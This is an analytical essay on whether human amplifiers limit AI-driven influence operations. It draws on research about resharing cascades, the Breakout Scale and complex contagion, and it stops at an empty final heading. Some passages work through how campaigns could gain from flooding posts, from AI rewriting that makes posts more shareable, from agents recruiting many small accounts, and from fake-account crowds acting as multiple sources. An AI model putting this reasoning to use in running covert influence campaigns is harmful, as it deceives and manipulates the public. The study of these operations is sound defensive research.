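# Human amplifiers as the bottleneck in AI-driven influence at scale

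## What would it mean for human amplifiers to be the bottleneck?

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour in a target population. Governments, political parties, militaries and firms for hire all run them. For most of the social media era, these operations needed a lot of people to write posts, invent personas and answer replies in language that the target audience would accept as its own. Generative AI has removed much of that labour. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network analysis firm Graphika, found that campaigns using AI now produce material faster and on a larger scale.

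A post from a new account with no followers reaches almost nobody, however well a language model wrote it. Some people therefore claim that mass AI content matters mainly when a human amplifier picks it up. A human amplifier is a real person or human-run outlet whose sharing puts content before a large existing audience, such as a minister, a podcaster, a guitarist or a newspaper. People who accept this claim can mean quite different things by it.

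### The chain from post to effect

A campaign must produce content, keep its accounts from being shut down, get its first views, get amplified, and change what somebody believes or does. Other analysts divide this process differently. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) offers a phase-by-phase model meant to help investigators detect and disrupt operations sooner. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulates campaigns of up to 100,000 AI agents as a sequence of planning, platform action, exposure, interpretation, measurement and adaptation. The last two steps can make the process loop, because an operator who sees which posts found an audience can make more like them.

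AI has clearly made the first link, production, easier, and it is starting to do the same for the second. Platforms delete fake accounts in bulk, and replacing them used to be tedious. When the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote *Political Disinformation and AI* in 2023, Meta had just removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to a single Chinese campaign. In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in The New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that hundreds of AI agents (AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers and accounts) had on their own opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with false posts. US officials told the paper that agents had handled every stage, from creating the accounts to coordinating the messages. An operator controls all of these stages. The reporters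 also called the campaigns crude.

First views are harder to get, because they have to come from strangers. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (Renée DiResta, 2026) reports that six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the 2022 US midterms produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, got no likes. Likes are a poor measure of views, since people read plenty of tweets they never like. Still, the figure makes it hard to believe that the networks were short of tweets.

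### Reach and persuasion

Reach is the number of people who see a message, and persuasion is how much it changes them. Experiments on AI propaganda nearly always measure only persuasion, because the experimenter shows the text to every participant. Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* describes an experiment by Michael Tomz, Josh Goldstein and three colleagues, who found that AI-generated propaganda persuades people who read it. A real campaign could still fail to persuade anyone if people didn't read its text.

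A campaign can also have reach without changing beliefs, and some operators may not mind. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University described their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and uses influencers to spread them in communities likely to believe them. They followed 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president's supposed extravagance, choosing ones with distinctive words. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the campaign did, so they could count posts containing both words as talk about the story. In the week after a story appeared, it made up on average about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on X.

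Linvill thinks the campaign aims to influence what people discuss, which can sway policymakers who mistake the discussion for public opinion. A keyword count can't establish how many posters believed the story, and it may well include mockery and rebuttal as well as endorsement. But it does show why "effect" needs specifying before anyone asks what limits it, since a campaign can change a conversation largely through reach but also needs persuasion to change a vote.

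### Three versions of the claim

A bottleneck is the stage of a campaign that most limits its total effect, so that easing other stages changes little. With that definition, the claim about human amplifiers splits into three:

(a) Distribution limits campaigns more than production does.

(b) High-reach humans are the main way past that limit.

(c) Without those humans, extra AI content has almost no effect.

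Each claim goes further than the one before. Someone can accept (a) and reject (b) by pointing to the recommender system, the software that decides which posts a platform shows to each user. If that software puts a video from an unknown account into millions of feeds, distribution was the hard part, but no influential person provided it. Someone can also accept (b) and reject (c), arguing that small audiences add up or that some operations never wanted a large one.

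Schneier made the first of those two objections to (c) in 2023. He imagined AI-run accounts that chat about an invented everyday life, join interest groups and only occasionally say something political. One such account has negligible influence, he wrote, but thousands or millions would have a lot more. The second objection appears in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, which quotes Anthropic's April 2025 account of a firm that ran fake personas for paying clients. Anthropic concluded that the field needed ways to evaluate operations built on "relationship building and community integration". Such an operation might target only a few hundred well-chosen acquaintances.

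The word "bottleneck" also implies a ceiling, a point past which more posts stop producing more audience. Suppose a campaign's effect is the number of posts, times the average audience per post, times the chance that a viewer is moved. Doubling any of the three doubles the effect, so no stage is a bottleneck, however small its number. Claim (b) doesn't require a ceiling, because it can hold even if the audience keeps growing in proportion to the number of posts.

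### Where the idea comes from

The idea that human amplifiers are the bottleneck comes from an older theory, the two-step flow of communication. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. They expected to find that radio and newspapers influenced voters directly, but found that conversation mattered more. They proposed that ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and then from these leaders to everyone else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the theory in *Personal Influence* (1955), using a study of women in Decatur, Illinois.

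Today's influencers only partly resemble the opinion leaders Katz and Lazarsfeld described. Those were ordinary people, found at every social level, who influenced family, friends and neighbours. They mostly added trust to a broadcast that already had reach, whereas a human amplifier gives a fake account the audience it lacks, and perhaps trust too. The two-step flow therefore supports the general idea that people stand between a message and its effect, but it offers little support for the specific idea that the people who matter are the few with millions of followers.

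The modern argument took shape around language models. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) drew on a workshop of 30 specialists held in October 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It listed four things a propagandist would need: a capable model, access to it, a means of distributing its output, and an audience that the output affects. The first two were reasonable worries at the time, but by 2026 they are much smaller obstacles than distributing the output and affecting an audience. The campaigns in the Times report, for example, ran on Chinese models that anyone can download. The paper did not rank the four needs, but it noted that users' attention on social media was already "spread thin".

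Schneier did rank them later in 2023, and his view matches version (a). He wrote that "the hard part is distribution," because a propagandist needs fake accounts to post from and others to push the material into the mainstream.

Version (b) appeared in 2024. At the end of May, OpenAI disclosed for the first time that covert propagandists had been using its models, and said that the operations had not reached large audiences. Ben Nimmo, the company's lead investigator of such operations, said in an NPR report carried by WFDD that new technology had not rid propagandists of "the old problem" of getting people to believe what they posted. In *Propagandists are using AI too—and companies need to be open about it* (2024), an essay for MIT Technology Review, Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta argued more generally that production is only the first step, and that campaigns that get neither algorithmic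 amplification nor influencer pickup are often "just tweeting into the void". Real influencers with enthusiastic audiences consistently drive the public conversation, which is why a well-funded adversary such as China sometimes hires them.

The essay is worded more carefully than the slogan people might take from it. It names two ways out of the void, one of which is an algorithm, and it includes the qualifier "often". It also qualifies its judgement that real influential accounts have far more potential than AI-powered fakes with "at this point", meaning June 2024. None of this amounts to version (c).

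DiResta returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an article in Lawfare. It opens with Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, whereas in the earlier examples AI wrote the posts. The article grants that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, and treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. The 2023 report, the 2024 essay and the 2026 article are consistent, but they should not count as three independent confirmations, because DiResta was an author of all three and Goldstein of the first two.

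Operators seem to want human-run outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, also from October 2026, describes two campaigns that posed as journalists and a think tank. One of the campaigns worked to plant articles.

### The Breakout Scale

If reach matters this much, investigators need a way to grade it. They usually use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo set out in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and explained more fully in a chapter of Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). Breakout is the movement of content from an operation's own accounts into genuine communities, other platforms or the news. The scale is based on how many communities and how many platforms the content reaches.

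Category One covers influence operations that stay within one community on one platform. A cluster of bots that retweet only each other belongs here. A hyperpartisan Facebook page with thousands of followers also belongs here if its posts never spread beyond those followers, because the posts reach only people who are already persuaded.

A Category Two operation either appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its original community, or reaches several communities on a single platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion was a Category Two because it posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums but usually drew no response from real users.

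In Category Three, several communities on each of several platforms share the content. Nimmo treats this as a possible tipping point because reporters who cover the internet may soon notice it.

Category Four begins when mainstream media report the content uncritically, even if they don't endorse it. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times illustrated a story about a backlash against Starbucks with two tweets, both from Russian troll accounts. This exposed the tweets to a new audience and lent them the newspaper's credibility.

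Category Five requires a celebrity, broadly defined to include politicians, to repeat the claim. Nimmo ranks this above press coverage because a candidate who repeats a claim tends to set off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star can bring it to people who do not follow news.

Category Six covers consequences outside the media. The 2020 version requires a policy response, some other concrete action, or a call for violence. The 2022 version also includes a credible and specific risk of a real-world effect.

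An operation can skip categories. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, spent most of its time in Category Two, where a set of cartoon-cat accounts retweeted its videos to one another. Then Venezuela's foreign minister shared one of the videos with 1.7 million followers, which briefly put the operation in Category Five. Nimmo advises grading such moments separately instead of giving a long campaign a single score.

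The scale measures potential impact, and Nimmo states that being seen is necessary but not sufficient for success. Categories Four and Five are defined by the involvement of journalists and celebrities, so high-scoring operations have human amplifiers by definition, and finding them there is not evidence for version (b). A low score also doesn't show that an operation failed if it was the patient, relationship-building kind that *Towards A New Toolkit* describes.

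### What volume buys

Suppose version (b) is right. Does it follow that flooding a platform with AI posts is pointless? An invented example suggests otherwise.

Suppose a campaign publishes 10,000 posts and each gets 5 views from people scrolling past, for a total of 50,000 views. Each post also has a 1 in 20,000 chance that a large account shares it and brings 2 million more views. Across 10,000 posts, the expected number of such shares is 0.5, which adds 1 million expected views. Amplifiers therefore supply about 95% of the expected views.

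The average hides what usually happens, however. If *p* is the chance of pickup for one post, *N* is the number of posts, and the chances are independent, then the probability of at least one pickup is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With these numbers, the probability of at least one pickup is about 39%. Three times out of five, the campaign gets its 50,000 views and nothing else, and an investigator who found it would call it a failure. If AI makes posts ten times cheaper, the same budget buys 100,000 of them. The expected number of pickups rises to 5, and the probability of at least one rises to about 99%, even though amplifiers are no more likely to pick up any given post.

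The alternative is to pay an amplifier directly. In this example, one hired influencer with an audience of the same size is worth as much as the pickups expected from 20,000 posts, so the choice between flooding and hiring depends on price. AI has cut only the price of flooding.

The formula depends heavily on posts being picked up independently, which may not be true in real campaigns. Suppose all the posts push a single story, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that large accounts want to tell it. If they do, each post has a 1 in 2,000 chance of pickup; otherwise, no post has any chance. The expected number of pickups is still 0.5, but the probability of getting at least one drops to just under 10%, and ten times as many posts would barely raise it. Using ten different stories would help. Language models are good at supplying those too, so correlation limits repetitive campaigns more than AI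 campaigns in general.

Attention can also saturate. The people who run large accounts look at only so many posts in a day. If they already see all they can take in, posting ten times as much cuts each post's chance of being seen to a tenth, and the campaign gains nothing.

| Assumption | Posts | Views without pickup | Expected pickups | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
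| Independent chances | 100,000 | 500,000 | 5 | 99% |
| One story, 1 in 10 chance that it appeals | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 | 9.9% |
| One story, 1 in 10 chance that it appeals | 100,000 | 500,000 | 5 | 10% |
| Amplifiers' attention already full | 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 39% |

Human amplifiers are strictly a bottleneck on the campaign's total reach only in the last row, because it is the only one where extra posts bring no extra pickups. In the single-story case, the ceiling is on the chance that the story breaks out at all. With independent chances, there is no ceiling until nearly every large account has picked up a post, even though amplifiers supply almost the whole audience. In every row, version (c) also needs a reason to dismiss the views in the third column. Half a million views may well be worth very little if they come from strangers scrolling past, but might be worth a good deal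 if they come from members of groups that the fake accounts have spent a year joining.

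## How much of online spread comes from large accounts?

The invented campaign above got views only from strangers scrolling past and from a rare share by a large account. Real posts also spread when ordinary users share them with their own followers. If this sharing could carry a post to millions of people, high-reach humans would not be the main way past the distribution limit, and version (b) of the claim would be false.

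### A model of resharing

The simplest model treats resharing as a simple contagion, meaning spread in which a single exposure can be enough for a person to adopt something or pass it on. Everyone who sees a post has the same small chance of resharing it, whatever anyone else does. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of reshares that one posting leads to:

R = average audience × chance of resharing

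If R is 0.5, the original post leads to half a reshare on average, that half leads to a quarter, and so on. For any R below 1, the expected total number of postings, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is above 1, each round of resharing is on average larger than the one before. The cascade (the chain of reshares that starts from one post) can then grow until no one is left to reshare the post.

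Suppose every user has 100 followers, and each follower has a 0.005 chance of resharing what they see. Each posting then leads to 0.5 reshares on average (R = 0.5), so an ordinary post leads to 2 postings in total, including the original, and about 200 exposures. If an account with 1 million followers reshares the post, that adds 1 million direct exposures, which produce 5,000 further reshares. Each of those starts a small cascade with about 200 exposures, adding about 1 million more. The large account's reshare therefore produces about 2 million exposures, as many as 10,000 ordinary posts.

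The large account's own followers made up only half of the extra exposures, and people with 100 followers each supplied the rest. But none of those exposures would have happened without the large account. In this model, the share that comes directly from the large account is always 1 − R, so it rises as people become less willing to reshare.

Real audiences are far more unequal than in the example. Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, mapped the followers of active Twitter users in 2009. The median account had 85 followers, the mean was 557, and the largest account had nearly 4 million, about 47,000 times the median. A few hubs (accounts with far more followers than most) therefore raise the average audience, and with it R, well above what a typical user would produce.

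### The shape of real cascades

In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), Goel, Watts and Goldstein traced who picked up what from whom in seven online settings. These included links to news stories and YouTube videos on Twitter, a Yahoo charity campaign, an online game and a paid internet phone service. In every setting, at least 73% of cascades never spread beyond the first person, and the average cascade contained between 1.1 and 1.4 people. Putting those averages into the formula gives an R between about 0.1 and 0.3.

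Averages like these could hide rare epidemics. Bird flu has probably jumped to humans many times and died out after a few cases, yet the 1918 pandemic infected more than 500 million people. Goel and colleagues looked for epidemics online and didn't find any. Cascades of more than ten people accounted for less than 10% of the posts, purchases and other acts they tracked. The four largest cascades, all on Twitter, were shallow. In two of them, almost everybody got the link directly from one user with a very large following.

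A sample of fewer than 4 million acts may be too small to catch a one-in-a-million event, so Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) collected about a billion cascades for *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*. The cascades came from a year of Twitter posts that linked to popular news, video, image and petition sites. Only about 1 in 4,000 reached 100 people, but that still left 219,855 to study.

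Structural virality distinguishes a broadcast, in which many people reshare from one account, from person-to-person spread over many generations. It is the average distance between all pairs of people in a cascade, counting one step for each reshare that links them. If 99 people all reshare from one account, nearly every pair is two steps apart, so the structural virality is just under 2. It stays near 2 however large the broadcast gets. If 100 people form a single line instead, each resharing from the one before, the structural virality is about 34.

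For pictures and videos, median structural virality was below 3 even among cascades of 10,000 reposts or more. The correlation between size and structural virality was roughly zero for pictures and videos, 0.04 for petitions and 0.2 for news. So large cascades generally didn't get large by going through more generations of sharing. Goel and colleagues concluded that popularity depended largely on the size of the largest broadcast.

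This is good evidence for version (b), but it is weaker for the kind of material that influence operations usually push. Petitions had a median structural virality between 7 and 8, about the same as a branching tree three or four generations deep, and the largest news cascades came close. The researchers suspected that celebrities drove the spread of pictures and videos, whereas petitions had few large broadcasters behind them. An invented story about a president's jewellery probably spreads more like news than like a celebrity's photo.

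The same team then simulated nearly 100 billion cascades on artificial networks of 25 million users, including a few hubs with up to a million followers. With R at about 0.5, the simulation roughly matched how often real posts reached 100 people and how viral their structure was. When the researchers gave everyone similar audiences, large cascades had to pass through many generations, but most of the large cascades on Twitter had not. Hubs also make R = 1 a less sharp boundary than the formula suggests, because a cascade that is dying out can reach a hub and start growing again. The simulation with hubs still produced less varied cascades than Twitter did.

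Neither study measured views. A post that nobody reshares counts as a cascade of one, whether its author has 4 million followers or 85. Counting posts therefore understates how much large accounts contribute to what people see, and it can't show what percentage of views they account for. The data also predate Twitter's switch to a feed that ranks posts by predicted interest.

### The case against influentials

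Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, had earlier reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested the idea, which grew out of the two-step flow, that a minority of opinion leaders drives changes in public opinion. They simulated 10,000 people, each of whom influenced a few others chosen at random, and gave one person a new opinion. Everyone else adopted it only when a large enough fraction of the people who influenced them had done so. "Influentials" were the 10% who influenced the most people.

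In Watts and Dodds's model, almost anyone could start a large cascade if the network allowed large cascades at all. In a network where the average person influenced three others, influentials influenced about six, but the cascades they started were barely larger than average. The early adopters who kept large cascades going were mostly easily influenced people. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind and dry fuel rather than on anything special about the spark.

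The adoption rule explains part of the result. A person with many contacts needs many of them to adopt first, so well-connected people are slow to join in. Watts and Dodds also tried a simple-contagion rule, under which well-connected people adopt more easily. The most connected people then became important as early adopters in sparse networks. The cascades they started were still larger, but less than proportionally to their number of contacts.

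A bigger reason to doubt that the result applies to human amplifiers is that the models limited how influential anyone could be. In the basic model, nobody was many times more influential than average. Even in a version with "hyperinfluentials", the top person influenced 119 others, and Watts and Dodds knew of no study in which somebody had directly influenced more than 100. They deliberately left out the people an influence operation most wants, media personalities and popular bloggers, whose influence they considered different in kind.

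The effect of the starter's audience also depends on the size of the cascade. In the simulations, large cascades took over much of the population, so the starter's own audience hardly affected the final total. Cascades don't spread that far when R is below 1. In the branching model, a first poster with an audience of *A* then gets *A*/(1 − R) expected exposures, which is proportional to *A*. Watts and Dodds similarly noted that the size of their small cascades depended mostly on the starter's immediate circle. Nearly all the cascades in the Twitter studies were small.

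Jacob Goldenberg and other marketing researchers disputed the simulations with data. *The Role of Hubs in the Adoption Process* (2009) found that hubs on a large social network tended to adopt things early, even when they weren't especially innovative. The three Twitter studies, all of which Watts co-authored, answer the question about online sharing more directly. They don't refute the 2007 paper, which was about people changing one another's opinions, because someone can reshare a link without changing their mind.

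### Crowded feeds

A large account can help a campaign only if its owner notices the campaign's posts. Hodas and Lerman (2012), in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, tracked 2,072 links across Twitter in autumn 2010 and measured how often people reshared a link that had appeared in their feed exactly once. The chance of resharing was roughly inversely proportional to the number of accounts a person followed. Their fitted formula gives about 3.4% for someone who follows 10 accounts, 0.6% for someone who follows 100 and 0.09% for someone who follows 1,000. These figures are probably high for posts in general, because the researchers chose links that many people had spread.

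They favoured the explanation that Twitter showed the newest posts first and people started reading at the top, so in a busy feed new posts soon pushed older ones out of sight. In a related result, *Quantifying Information Overload* (2014) found that users who received different volumes of posts differed strikingly in their susceptibility to social contagion.

A second paper by Hodas and Lerman, *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (2013), compared Twitter with Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. According to the paper, well-connected people amplify an epidemic but inhibit the spread of information, because they overlook much of what reaches them. "Well-connected" here means following many accounts, not having many followers. A celebrity who follows 50 friends may have an uncrowded feed, but a campaign's fake accounts are unlikely to be among the 50. The campaign can more easily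 reach a journalist who follows 3,000 sources, but the journalist is less likely to notice its posts.

AI could make the crowding worse. If mass-produced posts doubled the volume of everybody's feed and people read no more than before, every post, including the campaign's own, would be half as likely to be reshared. In the earlier example, R would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and a post's expected exposures would fall from 200 to about 133.

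### If AI makes posts more shareable

AI might also make people who notice a post more likely to reshare it. Qian, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Designed to Spread*, built a system that rewrites a message to get a chosen audience to spread it further, while keeping its meaning. They first trained a neural network on X posts to predict whether one user would repost or reply to a message from another. A second network learned by trial and error which features of a message to adjust, such as its emotion or its use of a story, and GPT-4 rewrote the message. The system earned a reward when the predicted spread rose and the meaning stayed close to the original.

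The researchers tested it on the 40 lowest-scoring of 200 messages about the Paris Olympics. It raised the predicted score by 20.69% for text and 11.20% for images. Asking a language model to rewrite the text raised the score by 14.03%, so most of the gain for text needed no special training. In a separate test, 100 X users compared original and rewritten versions and preferred to share the rewritten one 62.36% of the time.

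Qian and colleagues did not measure reshares on a live platform, so these results do not establish a 20% rise in real resharing. The starting messages were weak, and participants who had to choose between two versions might have shared neither in practice.

Suppose, though, that AI rewriting did raise the chance of resharing by 20%. The benefit would depend heavily on where R started.

| R before | Expected postings | R after a 20% rise | Expected postings |
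|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.08 | No finite total in the model |

At an R of 0.2, which is typical of the settings in the 2012 study, the gain is about 5%. At 0.8, the same improvement multiplies the total by five. Above 1, some cascades would still die out early by chance, but others would keep growing until they ran short of new people. Most content seems to be far below 1, though a few things get close. Goel and colleagues mention earlier estimates ranging from about 0.14 for links between blogs to 0.99 for chain letters.

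More shareable posts would also do better with large accounts. In the campaign with 10,000 posts, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of pickup, a 20% rise in that chance increases the probability of at least one pickup from 39% to 45%. Followers also reshare more, so the expected exposures from a pickup by an account with 1 million followers go from 2 million to 2.5 million. Together, the two changes raise the expected audience from pickups by half. In this model, better AI writing makes human amplifiers more useful to a campaign, and doesn't replace them unless R gets close to 1.

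### Which large account will act?

Large accounts can supply most of a story's audience even if nobody can predict which account will do it. Bakshy and colleagues tested how predictable this was, using 74 million cascades that 1.6 million Twitter users started in late 2009. They used each user's record in the first month to predict the average size of that user's cascades in the second. Of the factors they tested, only the user's follower count and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before improved the predictions. Users in the group with the largest predicted cascades had at least about 1,870 followers and an average of 6.2 past reposts per link, and the model predicted about 8.7 additional posts for each new link.

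The predicted averages for groups of similar users were almost exactly right, with an R² of 0.98. (R² measures how well predictions fit, with 1 being perfect, and is unrelated to the reproduction number.) For individual users, R² was only 0.34. Large cascades tended to come from people with many followers and a good record, but most such people didn't start large cascades. Links that paid raters found more interesting spread further on average, but information about content, including these ratings, didn't improve predictions for particular links.

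Suppose 1,000 accounts have a million followers each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a given story. On average, one of them shares it and brings the story nearly all of its audience. Anyone who predicts that a particular account will share it will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. Afterwards, the account that did share it looks like the obvious cause, because people overlook the others. Watts and Dodds warned against this kind of hindsight. Case studies of influence operations are particularly prone to it because they often start from a story that spread widely and work backwards.

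Bakshy and colleagues advised marketers to target many potential influencers at once and rely on their average effect. They also calculated which users would produce the most reposting per dollar, assuming that each person charges one cent per follower for a sponsored tweet and that there is a fixed cost to find and recruit them. With no fixed cost, the least influential users, who had about 14 followers each, produced more than 15 times as much reposting per dollar as the most influential. At a fixed cost of $100 per person, fairly ordinary users were still the best value. The most influential users became the best value only when the fixed cost reached about $1,000 per person.

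The comparison counts reposts, not views. At one cent per follower, a dollar buys access to 100 followers whether they belong to one account or several, so the advantage of small accounts is that their followers repost more readily. Still, the fixed cost is the part that AI agents seem most likely to reduce, since they could cheaply find and message thousands of small accounts. If enough of those people cooperated, a campaign could use many ordinary humans instead of a few prominent ones, which would weaken version (b). Bakshy and colleagues cautioned that they had only observed links that users chose to post themselves, and that links posted at an outsider's request might spread quite differently.

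## When do people need several sources, and can fake accounts supply them?

The resharing model assumed that one exposure can be enough to make someone share a post. If people need to hear something from several sources before sharing it, large accounts are at a disadvantage. An account with a million followers can reach all of them in a day, but each follower has heard from only one source. A crowd of fake accounts might supply the other sources.

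### Thresholds

In a threshold model, each person has a number, θ, and adopts a behaviour once at least θ of their contacts have adopted it. Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling both published such models in 1978 to explain how a few people can set off a chain reaction. If θ is 1, the behaviour is a simple contagion. If θ is 2 or more, it is a complex contagion, which means a person needs exposure from several sources before adopting it. Watts and Dodds's simulated citizens also had thresholds, but as fractions of their contacts.

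In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Damon Centola and Michael Macy (2007) stressed the difference between the number of sources and the number of exposures. If you have a 10% chance of catching a cold each time you meet an infected colleague, your chance of having caught it after seven meetings is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, so repeated contact with one carrier can be enough. A complex contagion requires several sources, and seven posts from the same account, even a celebrity's, still count as one.

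Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people might wait for others. Some acts, such as joining a strike, are only worthwhile if enough people take part. A surprising claim is more credible when different people repeat it, because it is then less likely that one of them made it up. Friends who take part in something make it seem legitimate. Emotions can also build up in a crowd. Credibility is probably the most important of these for influence operations, because they invent much of their material. Centola and Macy thought that people need confirmation most when a story comes from a socially distant contact, and a stranger's account on X is a very distant one.

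Acts that are costly, risky or controversial tend to be complex, such as joining a dangerous social movement, migrating or using an unproven technology. News of a job opening or a football score is simple, since people pass it on after hearing it once. Rumours can be either. Some spread on first hearing, but people may want several confirmations before repeating a bizarre urban legend.

A campaign may want both kinds of behaviour from the same viewer. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 fake videos in which well-known actors seem to denounce the Democratic Party. Researchers traced the accounts that posted them to Matryoshka, a Russian bot network. Every video ends by asking viewers to share it and not to support Democratic candidates. A viewer might share a clip on impulse because it is shocking or funny.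 Changing a vote is a bigger step, and someone considering it is more likely to care what others think.

### The weakness of long ties

Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties, such as those between acquaintances, are especially good at spreading things because they connect groups that otherwise have no contact. Centola and Macy accepted this for diseases and job news, but not for complex contagions.

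Suppose 1,000 people stand in a circle, each knows the two nearest people on either side, and everyone adopts a behaviour once two people they know have adopted it. If two people standing side by side start, the next person on each side knows both of them and adopts it too. The behaviour then spreads by one person per step in each direction and reaches everybody in about 500 steps.

Suppose one of the first two adopters swaps their nearest contact for somebody on the far side of the circle. A disease would spread along this long tie and start a second outbreak. In a complex contagion, the distant person does not adopt, because they have heard from only one adopter. The swap also leaves the nearest contact one source short, so the spread stalls on that side. If the other adopter makes a similar swap, the spread stops altogether.

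Centola and Macy concluded that complex contagions depend mainly on the width of the bridges between groups, roughly the number of ties in each bridge. They suggested this as one reason social movements so often spread from one district to the next, since neighbouring places tend to share many ties. Wide bridges can also span long distances. *Complex contagions* (2022) gives the example of Facebook, where large networks of peers can reinforce one another without living nearby.

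A large account has long ties to many followers, but it gives each of them only one source. If people always needed several sources before acting, a celebrity could tell everyone about a protest without getting anyone to attend.

### What two experiments found

To test the theory on people, Centola built an online health community with 1,528 volunteers, which he described in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). Each volunteer had a user name, an avatar and six or eight anonymous "health buddies", whom they couldn't contact. When someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to do the same. Centola randomly assigned the volunteers to either clustered networks, where a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies too, or random networks, where they generally weren't. Everyone had the same number of buddies in both.

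He ran six pairs of networks, each with between 98 and 144 people, for three weeks. On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. A second email made people significantly more likely to register, and a third helped a little more. Further emails had no significant effect, though few people received that many. Less than 15% of those who registered after one email returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

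The behaviour was not strictly complex, however, because each network started with a single source, so somebody must have registered after only one email. Registering was also easy. Centola expected people would need more reinforcement for harder things, such as starting a diet or getting vaccinated, but he didn't test this.

The buddies were strangers, which may be the most interesting detail for the question about fake accounts. The volunteers never spoke to them and knew nothing about them, yet were more likely to act when several buddies did. But the volunteers had joined a study that introduced the buddies as fellow members, so they had much less reason to suspect a fake than someone scrolling through X does.

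Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, studied the problem more directly by using fake accounts. They ran 39 Twitter bots with about 25,000 followers in total, many of whom followed several of the bots. In November and early December 2014, the bots jointly promoted eight new, harmless hashtags, including one that encouraged flu jabs and another that invited people to put a celebrity's face on a turkey.

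The researchers then compared two explanations of who retweeted the posts. In the simple one, a follower sees each tweet with probability *q*, and each tweet they see has the same chance, ρ, of producing a retweet. After *N* tweets, the probability of a retweet is

1 − (1 − ρ*q*)^*N*

In the complex model, the chance of a retweet depends only on how many different bots a person has seen, and it rises steeply around some threshold. The researchers couldn't observe which tweets people had read, so they tried a range of values for *q*. The complex model fitted better at every value, even with a penalty for its extra parameters. The difference was small when *q* was below 0.1, which may be the most realistic range for people with crowded feeds.

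People also chose how many of the bots to follow, so someone who followed five may have been unusually keen to join in, and more likely to retweet however many sources they saw. Still, the experiment is fairly direct evidence that several fake accounts can count as several sources, at least for jokes and good causes in 2014.

### When thresholds leak

The case against long ties assumed that nobody adopts below their threshold. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues relaxed that assumption in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), noting that studies of social contagion, including Centola's experiment, find a substantial chance of adoption after contact with just one adopter.

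They proved that, in ring-shaped networks like the one above, a very small chance of adopting after one contact is enough for long ties to speed up the spread again. The chance only has to be large compared with 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people. For a million people, 1/√*n* is one in a thousand. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so this isn't an exact cut-off. In simulations with 1,000 people, replacing half of the short ties with random ones sped up the spread once that chance was above 0.74%.

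On the ring, someone occasionally adopts after hearing from only one neighbour, which carries the behaviour past a gap where a short tie is missing. As the unbroken stretch of adopters grows, it gains more long ties, and eventually two of them happen to lead to the same distant person. That person now has two sources, so the two narrow bridges act as a wide one and the behaviour jumps across the ring. Eckles and colleagues also proved that adding long ties helps even when thresholds are strict, as long as all the short ties stay in place.

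Further simulations used maps of real social networks, including those of villages in China, India and Uganda and 40 American colleges on Facebook. Simulated people always adopted a behaviour after exposure to two sources, and had a 5% chance of adopting it after one. Adding 10% more ties at random made the behaviour spread faster than adding 10% more between people who already had a contact in common. In the Chinese villages, 10% more random ties made it spread faster than even 25% more ties between people with a shared contact. The direction of the effect was the same when the chance of adopting after one source was 0.1% instead of 5%.

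Eckles and colleagues simulated behaviour on real networks, whereas Centola observed real behaviour in artificial networks. Both results could be right. Centola's networks had at most 144 people, so a long tie couldn't shorten the path between people much. A political campaign has to spread across a whole country, where I expect long ties to have a greater advantage.

That helps large accounts, because their posts work like long ties to many communities at once. Even if only a few followers in each community act on a celebrity's post without needing a second source, their friends may then hear from both the celebrity and someone they know.

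### Combining a large account with a fake crowd

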